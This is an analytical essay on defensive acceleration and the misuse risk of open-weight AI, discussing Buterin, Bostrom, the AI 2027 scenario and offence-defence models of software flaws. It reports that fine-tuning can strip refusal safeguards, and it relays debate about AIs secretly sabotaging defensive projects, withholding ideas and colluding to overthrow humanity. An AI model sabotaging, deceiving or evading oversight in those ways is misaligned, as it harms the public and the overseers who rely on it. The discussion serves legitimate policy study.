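# Defensive acceleration and the misuse risk of open-weight AI

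## Open weights, defensive acceleration and the conflict between them

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a programme for speeding up technologies that protect people and distribute power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named it in November 2023. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once its developer has published it, nobody can recall it. Open weights matter to d/acc because AI is becoming a tool of defence, above all in software security, and if only a few companies hold that tool, everyone else depends on them. Publishing a model's weights removes this dependence, but it also gives the model to criminals and terrorists.

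### What a developer gives up by publishing

A language model is a very large formula, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in it, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the formula produces useful output. Anyone who has the file of weights and computers able to run it has a working copy of the model.

Most people use the strongest models without ever holding that file. They type a request, the request travels to the developer's servers, and an answer comes back. Since everything passes through its machines, the company can log a request, refuse it, close the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve agents, repair a fault for all users overnight, or withdraw the model altogether. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware, and there the developer can do none of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI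 Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as one-directional: a company can open a closed model later, but it cannot close an open one. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models itself.)

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. That training changes the weights, so a user who has the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on examples they choose. Tamper resistance is how well a published model's safeguards survive such changes. Tse and colleagues point out that a single success is enough, because whoever removes the safeguards can republish the modified model for others. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident. A developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

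Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The same limit applies to the benefits. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin said that people who run a model themselves keep their data private, can adapt the model to their own purposes, and do not depend on a service that could disappear or change. Buterin added that only models small enough for consumer hardware offer these benefits.

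Open-weight models are also somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the best open-weight model trails the best closed model by only several months. When a capability first appears in a closed model, this capability lag largely determines the adaptation buffer, which is the time society has to prepare before the capability becomes widely available.

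### Buterin's programme

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) replied a month later. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay would do great harm, but he disagrees with Andreessen about the direction progress should take. He argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others and that some reduce the harm others do. He does not expect the pursuit of profit alone to favor these technologies.

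Buterin wants to speed up four kinds of defensive technology. Large-scale physical defence deals with wars and disasters. It focuses more on supplies of food and energy than on blast shelters because most of the expected deaths in a nuclear catastrophe would come from disrupted supplies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* explains in its summary of the essay. Small-scale physical defence protects against disease through cleaner indoor air, quicker vaccines and monitoring for new pathogens. Cyber defence includes fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them and building systems whose security can be proved mathematically. Information defence helps people find out what is true without appointing an authority to tell them. Buterin's examples include prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts.

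The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The essay connects these by arguing that the offence-defence balance affects politics. This balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect, in a given field at a given level of technology. Where it favours defence, fewer people die and less wealth is wasted. Buterin thinks free government also does better there, and cites Switzerland, which is hard to invade. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, later added that when attacking is easy, somebody may be tempted to pose as everyone's protector and stay in power permanently.

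Buterin therefore refuses to solve the problem by putting one body in charge. In nine polls, he asked social media users whether they would rather see one organisation monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see everyone's AI delayed by ten years. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) sympathises with the result but notes that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder tend to want alternatives to central control. The polls are therefore poor evidence of public opinion, though they do show how little this group would trust any proposed monopolist.

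It is hard to tell which technologies are defensive. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely protective but may make a country readier to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. General-purpose AI models are especially hard to classify, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user means to repair the flaw or to break in.

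### Two ideas from Nick Bostrom

The "differential" in d/acc goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Writing about nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities, because once many share a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further. Open weights are hard to reconcile with this advice because publishing them takes a capability held by a few and makes it available to anyone within a day, whether or not the defences are ready.

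Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what happens if a dangerous technology arrives before the defences against it. The paper likens invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that people could make an atomic bomb from a metal object, some glass and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

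Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from committing a grave crime, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is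 false.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Reducing their number lowers the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many such people there would have to be for a new technology to lead to devastation, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If there are 8,000 of them and the number needed could be anything from one upward, cutting the group to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. That removes about 8 per cent of the risk (log 2 divided by log 8,000). Bostrom himself puts the reduction from halving the residual at 5 or 10 per cent.

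Limiting access, by contrast, can shrink the group by far more than half. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a random group of 10,000 people has about a one in a hundred chance of including any of them. This is the best arithmetic reason for caring who gets a dangerous capability, though the calculation leaves out theft and leaks.

Bostrom argues that differential development gains time but does not solve cases in which protection stays much harder than destruction. He thinks a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. The paper illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear around the neck to continuously upload video and sound for machines to interpret. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, explaining that readers already know them.

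Buterin accepts the differential development but rejects the policing. Nielsen argues that this leaves a gap if there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make, threaten civilisation, and are held back only by ignorance. In that case, he thinks d/acc is a good start but offers no way to avoid discovering the recipes. If no such recipes exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. Nobody knows whether they exist. Open weights add to the objection because they could end ignorance everywhere at once, by letting people question a capable model with no one supervising the answers.

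### The argument in four steps

Buterin's 2023 essay mainly lists protections to build and makes no general case for publishing AI models. The conflict between defensive acceleration and open weights arises once AI itself is used for defence.

1. Many people and institutions must hold the means of defence, or they will live at the mercy of whoever holds it for them.
2. They can hold it only through diffusion, the spread of AI capability from those who first have it to many other actors.
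3. The most complete form of diffusion is the publication of weights, which needs no one's permission and which no one can cut off.
4. Publication also reaches people who want to cause mass harm, and enables them to do harm that they could not do before.

Releasing a model's weights helps everybody defend themselves, but it also helps attackers, and nobody can reverse it. There are four ways to resolve this conflict, and each requires giving up something different.

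Someone could accept all four steps and still deny that the result is bad, arguing that diffusion helps defenders more than it helps attackers. This may be true in some fields but not others. In software, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and remove it permanently, but faces the patch gap, the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix on the systems at risk. Defenders' prospects look worse in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

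Others dispute the fourth step. They concede that published models reach dangerous people, but argue that the models give them little they lacked. The dispute is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. Part of the evidence comes from experiments on uplift, which measure how much a model's help improves someone's performance of a task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that there is no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models on record so far, but warns readers not to take this as evidence of safety. That warning is a little too strict, because the record is some evidence of safety, though most of it concerns models much weaker than those now available for download.

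A third group argues that many actors can have a capability without it being published for everyone. Developers can practise selective access, giving the capability to vetted defenders earlier, or in stronger form, than to the public. Hospitals, power companies and the maintainers of widely used software would be natural candidates. But selective access requires a gatekeeper to decide which defenders qualify, and d/acc was meant to avoid the need for gatekeepers. Open-weight models are also only months behind closed ones, so the defenders' head start will be short unless the developers of open-weight models hold back as well.

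The remaining reply is that people don't need AI capability to be safe. An air filter or a patched operating system protects someone who has never run a model, so a few capable organisations could make such protections and distribute them to everyone. Developers might also publish models trained without the dangerous knowledge, provided that users cannot easily put it back. This reply is the closest to the 2023 essay, but it works less well where defenders need the capability itself. Tse and colleagues list one such case as a benefit of open weights: defenders can run models on their own infrastructure for vulnerability research and incident response, which no finished product fully replaces.

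### Misuse, domination and loss of control

The four-step argument and most of what follows concern misuse by small groups. Two other dangers affect how much misuse risk a person should accept. One is domination, in which a government or company uses superior AI to rule everyone else. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them.

Measures against one of the three risks can worsen another. Keeping the strongest models inside a single closely guarded organisation is probably the surest protection against terrorists, but it gives that organisation the kind of power Buterin fears. In the interview with Wiblin, Buterin granted that central control would also let people shut down a dangerous system if they needed to, and would leave fewer rivals racing to build one first. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can reliably shut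 down every copy.

Spreading AI widely guards against domination only while the competitors stay roughly level. Buterin told Wiblin that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay constant. If growth is faster than exponential, he said, a small lead widens, and one sudden breakthrough could let its discoverer permanently overtake everyone else. Nielsen is even more doubtful, because information industries so often end with one or two winners. Publishing weights helps laggards catch up with what leaders have released, but not with a leader that releases nothing.

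The effect of openness on the risk of losing control of AI is less clear. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Open weights help researchers study how models work, but once the weights are released, no one can shut down every copy.

Wiblin suspects that much of the disagreement over AI policy is about trust in authority. Some people fear a permanent dictatorship more than anything a terrorist could do, while others would accept a lot of central control to prevent an engineered plague. These groups could disagree about whether to release a model's weights even if they agreed on every measurement of misuse risk.

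## Buterin's case for spreading capability, and the replies to it

In an interview and three essays between 2024 and 2026, Buterin discussed who should hold powerful AI and came closer to defending open-weight models than he had in 2023. He worries mainly about one company, government or machine pulling far ahead of everyone else. His case is much stronger as a response to that danger than to the danger of a terrorist using a downloaded model.

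### An argument about who is in charge

In the 2024 interview with Wiblin, Buterin described a future he called "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, would have its own AI. With so many people controlling their own AIs, no single actor could take over the world. Buterin said that any political theory developed before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would prefer this to one central AI. But he doubted that the competing AIs would stay equally capable for long.

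Buterin also argued that distrust of central power extends beyond American libertarians. People might accept their own government running the world's only advanced AI, but few would accept a government chosen at random from all the major ones. Much of the world is in roughly that position, since it will not build the leading models and has to hope that whoever does is friendly. For these countries, published weights have an advantage over any contract with a foreign supplier, because the supplier cannot take the weights back.

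Wiblin raised the opposing worry with Buterin, that a world of many powerful AIs would end in massive misuse. As a compromise, Buterin suggested that regulators exempt any model that runs on realistic consumer hardware and concentrate on the largest ones. This would reassure hobbyists and small companies, and it adds little risk while small models are weak, but a model of a given size becomes more capable every year. Buterin accepted this when he told Wiblin that any delay only gains time, because eventually even a laptop will run a superintelligence. In January 2025 he estimated that within five years a laptop would probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do then.

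The January essay, *d/acc*, explains the programme by describing what goes wrong when one part is missing. Defence without decentralisation means trusting a central authority that is often the source of the danger. Buterin's examples come from Covid. Governments funded research that makes viruses more dangerous, which may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. Defence without acceleration rewards whoever cheats and develops the technology anyway. Decentralisation without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. Buterin directs this last criticism at enthusiasts for "decentralized AI", some of whom call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as offence.

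By Buterin's standard, a technology should spread power and also be, as he puts it, naturally more effective for building and protecting than for destroying. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not count as defensive acceleration merely because it spreads power.

The open model in Buterin's essay is modest, and his scenario doesn't require anyone to publish the world's most capable model. He imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect it, and a person with a weak immune system relies on an open-source assistant on their own device to recommend the safest restaurants. The outbreak dies out within two months.

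### Slowing the dangerous part

Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay especially compelling: if strong AI is three years away, the world has no time to build all the defences he proposed, so it must also slow the dangerous technology down. He offered two measures in reply, and both reflect his thinking about open models.

Buterin would place legal liability first on users, because they decide what an AI does, and then on the companies that deploy and develop it. Critics object that this cannot work for open-weight models, which may have no deployer worth suing. He thinks the problem is manageable, since the most powerful models will probably be closed. As a general principle, he proposes a tax on control, under which people may build things they do not control, but must use part of any control they keep for society's purposes. This rule is easier on a developer who publishes weights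 because that developer can no longer prevent misuse, which is what worries critics of open weights.

Lawsuits will also not deter an attacker who is willing to die. Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This is more useful here because a hospital or laboratory has money and a fixed address, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to improve its security whoever the attacker is.

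Buterin's other measure is a way to pause AI by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so nobody could keep just one data centre running. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Such a pause could stop the training of a dangerous new model and most use of the largest published ones, but it would not affect a smaller model already downloaded to a home computer. Buterin designed the pause to slow a runaway superintelligence, and he calls both measures stopgaps.

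### The reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. By 2030 it ends in either something like utopia or human extinction, depending on whether the United States slows down to make its leading AI safe. In the bad ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, secretly infects most people with a dozen biological weapons, and then kills them within hours.

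In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters into buildings. He thinks such measures could stop existing airborne diseases from spreading, and that software security will eventually favour the defender. He expects an AI as powerful as the scenario's to arrive later than 2027, but does not try to settle when it will arrive or whether it would be hostile.

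Buterin argues that even an imperfect defence might deter an AI from attacking. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a great deal to lose, so a high probability that its attack would at least partly fail might be enough to stop it from trying. He concedes that a biological war waged by an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did to prepare.

Three things must be true for Buterin's case to hold. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. To protect people from an extremely persuasive AI, Buterin would give them their own loyal, locally run AIs, so that each person has help from an AI only slightly weaker than the persuasive one. He admits that giving everyone such an assistant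 would take a long time, but thinks politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies could have them sooner.

Buterin writes that many people oppose open weights because they think defence is unrealistic. They believe the only good outcome is for well-meaning people with a well-aligned AI (one that reliably does what it should) to reach superintelligence before anyone worse gets dangerous capabilities. Buterin replies that defence is unrealistic precisely in the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. He therefore argues that spreading technology helps to maintain a balance of power, and that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier because it helps to create the gap that makes defence unrealistic.

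Buterin supports spreading capability, but he would "definitely not go so far" as to call faster progress at the frontier good just because it happens in the open. He wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, which he thinks would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks the most robust way to slow it is probably a treaty limiting the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for armed forces. This fits reasonably well with his support for diffusion, because a hardware limit holds back whoever is in front and diffusion helps those behind, so both narrow the gap. He also calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as if they were nearly certain.

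### Armour, policing and the terrorist

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Armouring the sheep means making people and systems hard to harm, whoever attacks them. Hunting the wolves means finding dangerous people or machines and stopping them before they act. Bostrom's worldwide surveillance is the extreme case. Buterin objects to relying on this second approach because rival powers will each see the others' efforts as a threat, and because a powerful AI could seize the surveillance systems and turn them against the people they were meant to protect.

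Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with annotations on the web forum LessWrong the next day, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He wrote that this might be the only one of Buterin's policy recommendations he disagreed with. He also prefers armour where people have the choice, but he argued that they often don't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because it would not be feasible to give everyone body armour good enough to make murder impossible. He would decide case by case whether to rely on armour.

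The example shows that armour is sometimes impractical, but not that policing is enough. Policing works well enough against murder because most murderers kill very few people before the police catch them, and because fear of prison deters many would-be murderers. Neither check works on someone who wants to kill millions at once and does not expect to survive, so the police would have to stop that person before the first crime.

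Buterin's argument about rival AIs assumes attackers that are roughly matched with their opponents and that would lose something by failing. A terrorist group does not need an AI as good as the defenders' AI, because it needs only one successful attack.

If defences stop nine attacks in ten, a dominant AI that would lose its position after a failed attack has good reason not to try. But if ten groups that do not fear failure each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). With a hundred groups, it is almost certain. If defences stop 99 attacks in a hundred, the chance falls to about 10 per cent for ten groups but is still about 63 per cent for a hundred. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why defences that stop most attacks can deter a dominant AI without protecting against many groups that do not fear failure.

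Protective measures do better. Clean air, for example, slows a virus whether an AI, an army or a cult released it, and it reduces both the number of successful attacks and the damage they do. However, this kind of protection does not depend on a balance between rival AIs, and much of it does not depend on open weights either.

Buterin relies on two different arguments. The first, that spreading capability maintains a balance of power, supports open weights as a safeguard against a would-be ruler. The second, that better defences protect people from terrorists, supports open weights only where defenders need the models themselves to build or operate those defences. They often do in software security but mostly do not in ventilation. Timing is also a problem, because a model can be published in a day, while refitting the world's buildings takes years.

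Neither of Buterin's 2025 essays discusses terrorists, probably because he worries mainly about militaries. In January he thought militaries were most likely to be responsible if superintelligent AI led to catastrophe, and in July he called "military-adjacent actors" the primary source of risk. Keeping weights secret does little against a military that can build its own models or order a company to hand them over, so he has less reason to worry about publication. He comes closest to discussing terrorists when he warns that decentralisation without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. The warning is correct, but it does not help decide whether to publish an already dangerous model before the defences are ready.

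### Who would build the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, doubted that anyone would build defences in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, but noted that some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. He asked everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk those people out of their delusions. He added that even after Covid, governments had neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested massively in defences against the next pandemic.

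Buterin could reply that he is recommending these defences, not predicting them. After describing the personal AIs that would protect people from manipulation, he writes that this is what should happen and then asks whether it will. But this is only a partial answer, because the safety of publishing a model depends on the defences that will exist when people download it, and Yudkowsky's examples are evidence that there will be fewer of these than Buterin would like.

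Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a different objection in the same discussion. In *AI 2027*, all the best AIs belong to one hostile coalition, and those AIs would also design the defences. If a defence stood in the way of their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo agreed, writing that the AIs could run impressive defensive projects in public and leave out only the ones that would work against them.

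Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of AI takeovers, thought that AIs that held back ideas for defensive projects might get caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to go to this much trouble.

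Kokotajlo replied that if outside experts listed the ten best things OpenAI could do to avoid gathering too much power, OpenAI would quite possibly be doing none of them. Yet this would not convince the public that the company was evil, because people disagree about what it should do. He thought the staff of an AI company would be just as unable to agree that their AI was sabotaging them. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison unfair because a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, but he expected its leaders to trust it.

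Published models could help with Davidson's test, because outsiders could ask the same questions of an AI that the company does not control. But Demski's objection also applies to these models. Even with hundreds of AI companies, he wrote, all would use similar methods and data, and training data from one AI can make another act like it. An open-weight model trained on the outputs of a leading closed model would therefore be a poor independent check on it.

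None of this applies to terrorists, because a group that has downloaded a model cannot make the defenders' own models sabotage their work. The defenders can therefore trust their tools as much as before. Their problem is the one Yudkowsky raised, which is whether anyone will build the defences early enough.

### How close the rivals have to be

Buterin says others must "at least somewhat" keep up with the leader. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too far behind once AI is improving itself very quickly, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would delay a careful company by more than three months.

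Kokotajlo also answers Buterin's complaint that everyone else in *AI 2027* stands still. As he pictures the story, the leading companies spend 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors, so almost all the new inventions belong to them. He also distinguishes resisting an attack from winning a war. If France made its power grid impossible to hack, he wrote, it would still have to face an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

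Davidson disagreed, arguing that a six-month delay seems tolerable because building physical infrastructure takes years and a takeover would too. He concluded that a world in which only one company solves alignment is safer than people think, and that this is a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project. He and Kokotajlo may be assuming different speeds of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old rate. That lead could be decisive if the outcome depended on inventions, but it would matter less if factories and armies still took years to build.

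The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, which is close to the limit Kokotajlo and Davidson were arguing about. If Kokotajlo is right, published models are probably too far behind to hold a dominant AI in check during very rapid progress, but if Davidson is right, they may be close enough. A terrorist does not need a model near the frontier. A model that could help someone make a weapon in January can still do so in July, and the delay affects only how well defenders have prepared. The lag therefore reduces the benefit Buterin hopes for more than the harm his critics fear.

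Having several rival AIs might not help if they joined forces. Finnveden thought that a group of misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not betray the others to humans, who can offer a reward and have courts to enforce their promises. Finnveden favoured trying to make such deals but doubted that humans would offer enough or could tell which AI was telling the truth. Neither settled the matter, which leaves a serious gap in any argument that relies only on the number of AIs for safety.

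Kokotajlo disagrees with much of Buterin's argument but accepts his claim about open source. Beside the sentence saying that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier, he wrote only "I agree with this actually". He also agreed that building one dominant AI and making sure it is aligned is not the only way forward. But he thinks offence generally beats defence in AI, and he wants international coordination to govern its development. So someone can reject most of Buterin's optimism about defence and still worry about only a few companies holding the technology.

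One commenter, Yonathan Arbel, thought that both men had agreed too quickly. He wrote that they might be right if open models naturally favoured defence, but that users had "uncensored" many of the models in circulation by removing their safeguards. He added that the next great advance might need so little computing power that anyone could run it on a small cloud service. Arbel's comment brought misuse into a discussion that was otherwise almost entirely about rogue AI. It also challenges the assumption behind Buterin's hardware treaty that the most powerful models will stay in a few large data centres.

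### Plan C

The argument came up again in November 2026, in a dispute over what employees of AI companies should do. Some critics of the companies had adopted the slogan SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". They thought anyone who believes their employer is recklessly building a world-ending technology should resign and tell the public why. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, opposed this. He wanted to keep open an option he called Plan C.

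Under Plan C, as Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that take alignment seriously race to build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander supports Plan C but still favours campaigning for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

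Buterin compares Plan C with a message from an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. He says Alexander's plan is far more thoughtful, but that in practice both amount to almost the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He objects on moral grounds that he learned from Alexander's older essays. One principle is that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Another is that they should prefer what Alexander called asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric in this sense, but violence is not, because it works as well for bad people as for good people.

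A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon in this sense, since any company that believes it is good can use the same reasoning to justify racing. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects this to happen. If several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might see faster development or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. He also doubts the plan's assumptions that people can align a very powerful system at all, that they can separate its capabilities from its safety, and that the leader can stay in control during a race.

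These are good objections to Plan C, but the same two tests also raise problems for open weights. If every company published its strongest model, nobody would depend on a single supplier, but any terrorist could have those models too. And a published model is an asymmetric weapon only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

Buterin's essay also explains why he has sympathy for open-weight laboratories "in China and elsewhere". American critics call some of them "distillation attackers" because they train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, but Buterin says he has a hard time taking the insult seriously. According to EconoTimes, he argues that wider access can serve defensive and political purposes when countries would otherwise depend on a few firms. He adds that the leading companies' plans for sharing their wealth focus on their own countries' populations and include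 no enforceable way to share it with the rest of the world. A second report, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), says he thinks public weights could reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools.

All of these reasons concern dependence and domination, and they help explain why the two sides judge strong open-weight releases so differently. Under Plan C, the careful companies need a long lead to have time for safety work, and each such release shortens that lead. Supporters of the plan see this as a loss of needed time, while Buterin sees it as a limit on what the leaders can do to everyone else.

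Alexander sees both sides of the debate over open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says that only open weights let users truly own an AI, and that this could one day decide whether people live as free farmers or as serfs of a corporation. It also says that open weights make gatekeeping impossible and let criminals use the models to commit crimes.

Buterin has also suggested an arrangement that does not involve publishing a model's weights. EconoTimes describes it as a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split the weights across several jurisdictions, so that one organisation could not easily control the complete set. This addresses the danger that worries him most, a single owner. Unlike publication, it would also keep the model away from terrorists, because there would be no complete file to download and a thief would have to break into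 several places. But the countries holding the parts would have to agree on who may use the model and for what, which would make them gatekeepers. Buterin seems willing to accept some gatekeeping for the most dangerous systems, provided no gatekeeper can act alone.

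## When equal access helps the defender: the theory

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Defenders gain more than attackers in some fields and less in others. Even within one field, which side gains more can change as the tool improves.

### Why more effort can favour attack first and defence later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides in a conflict increase their investment together. One well-known definition of the offence-defence balance implies that the balance stays the same. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million should be just enough to overcome $2 million.

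A border wall shows why this can be wrong. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. Twice the money pays for a complete wall, which is far more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have notably favoured the defence.

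They find the same pattern in software. Here the attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the effort that attacker and defender put into searching, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is then

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender has missed. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly all of the ones it finds. When both search a great deal, the defender finds almost all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

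Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps with an old dispute in computer security. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find, so finding them does little for safety. In their model, this argument holds only when both sides search a little. A better tool has the same effect as more searching, so an AI model that both sides can download may help either attackers or defenders, depending on how much they could already find.

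### An illustration with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. The attacker finds 100p flaws, and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, which leaves the attacker with 100p(1 − p) flaws that the defender has not found. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, the attacker is left with 9. With tools that let each side find half, that number rises to 25, and with tools that let each side find nine-tenths, it falls back to 9. These numbers are invented for illustration.

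The calculation also assumes that every fix reaches every user. If users install only a share d of the fixes, the attacker keeps 100p(1 − pd):

| Share of flaws each side finds | Users install all fixes | Users install 80% | Users install 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If users install only half the fixes, better tools for both sides help the attacker throughout. In general, the number of flaws the attacker can use starts to fall only once p, the share of flaws each side finds, passes 1/(2d), where d is the share of fixes users install. This can happen only if users install more than half. Even then, the defender may end up worse off than at the start. Suppose both sides begin by finding a tenth of the flaws and then get a tool that finds all of them. The attacker ends up with fewer usable flaws than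 before only if users install more than about 91 per cent of the fixes.

Assuming that the two sides search independently may make the defender's position look worse than it is. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might overlap more than human experts do in the flaws they find, which would favour the defender. If both sides find exactly the same flaws and users install every fix, the attacker has none left to exploit. This is an argument for open weights, because defenders who have the attacker's model can look for the flaws it is likely to find. But users still have to install the fixes. If both sides find the same 90 flaws and users install half the fixes, the attacker can still exploit 45.

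Equal access also does not guarantee equal use. A small hospital that can download a model gains nothing from it if nobody there has time to run it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. In the paper's illustration, if an attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender finds 10, the attacker can still use 81, even after every flaw the defender found has been fixed.

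### Fields in which defence never catches up

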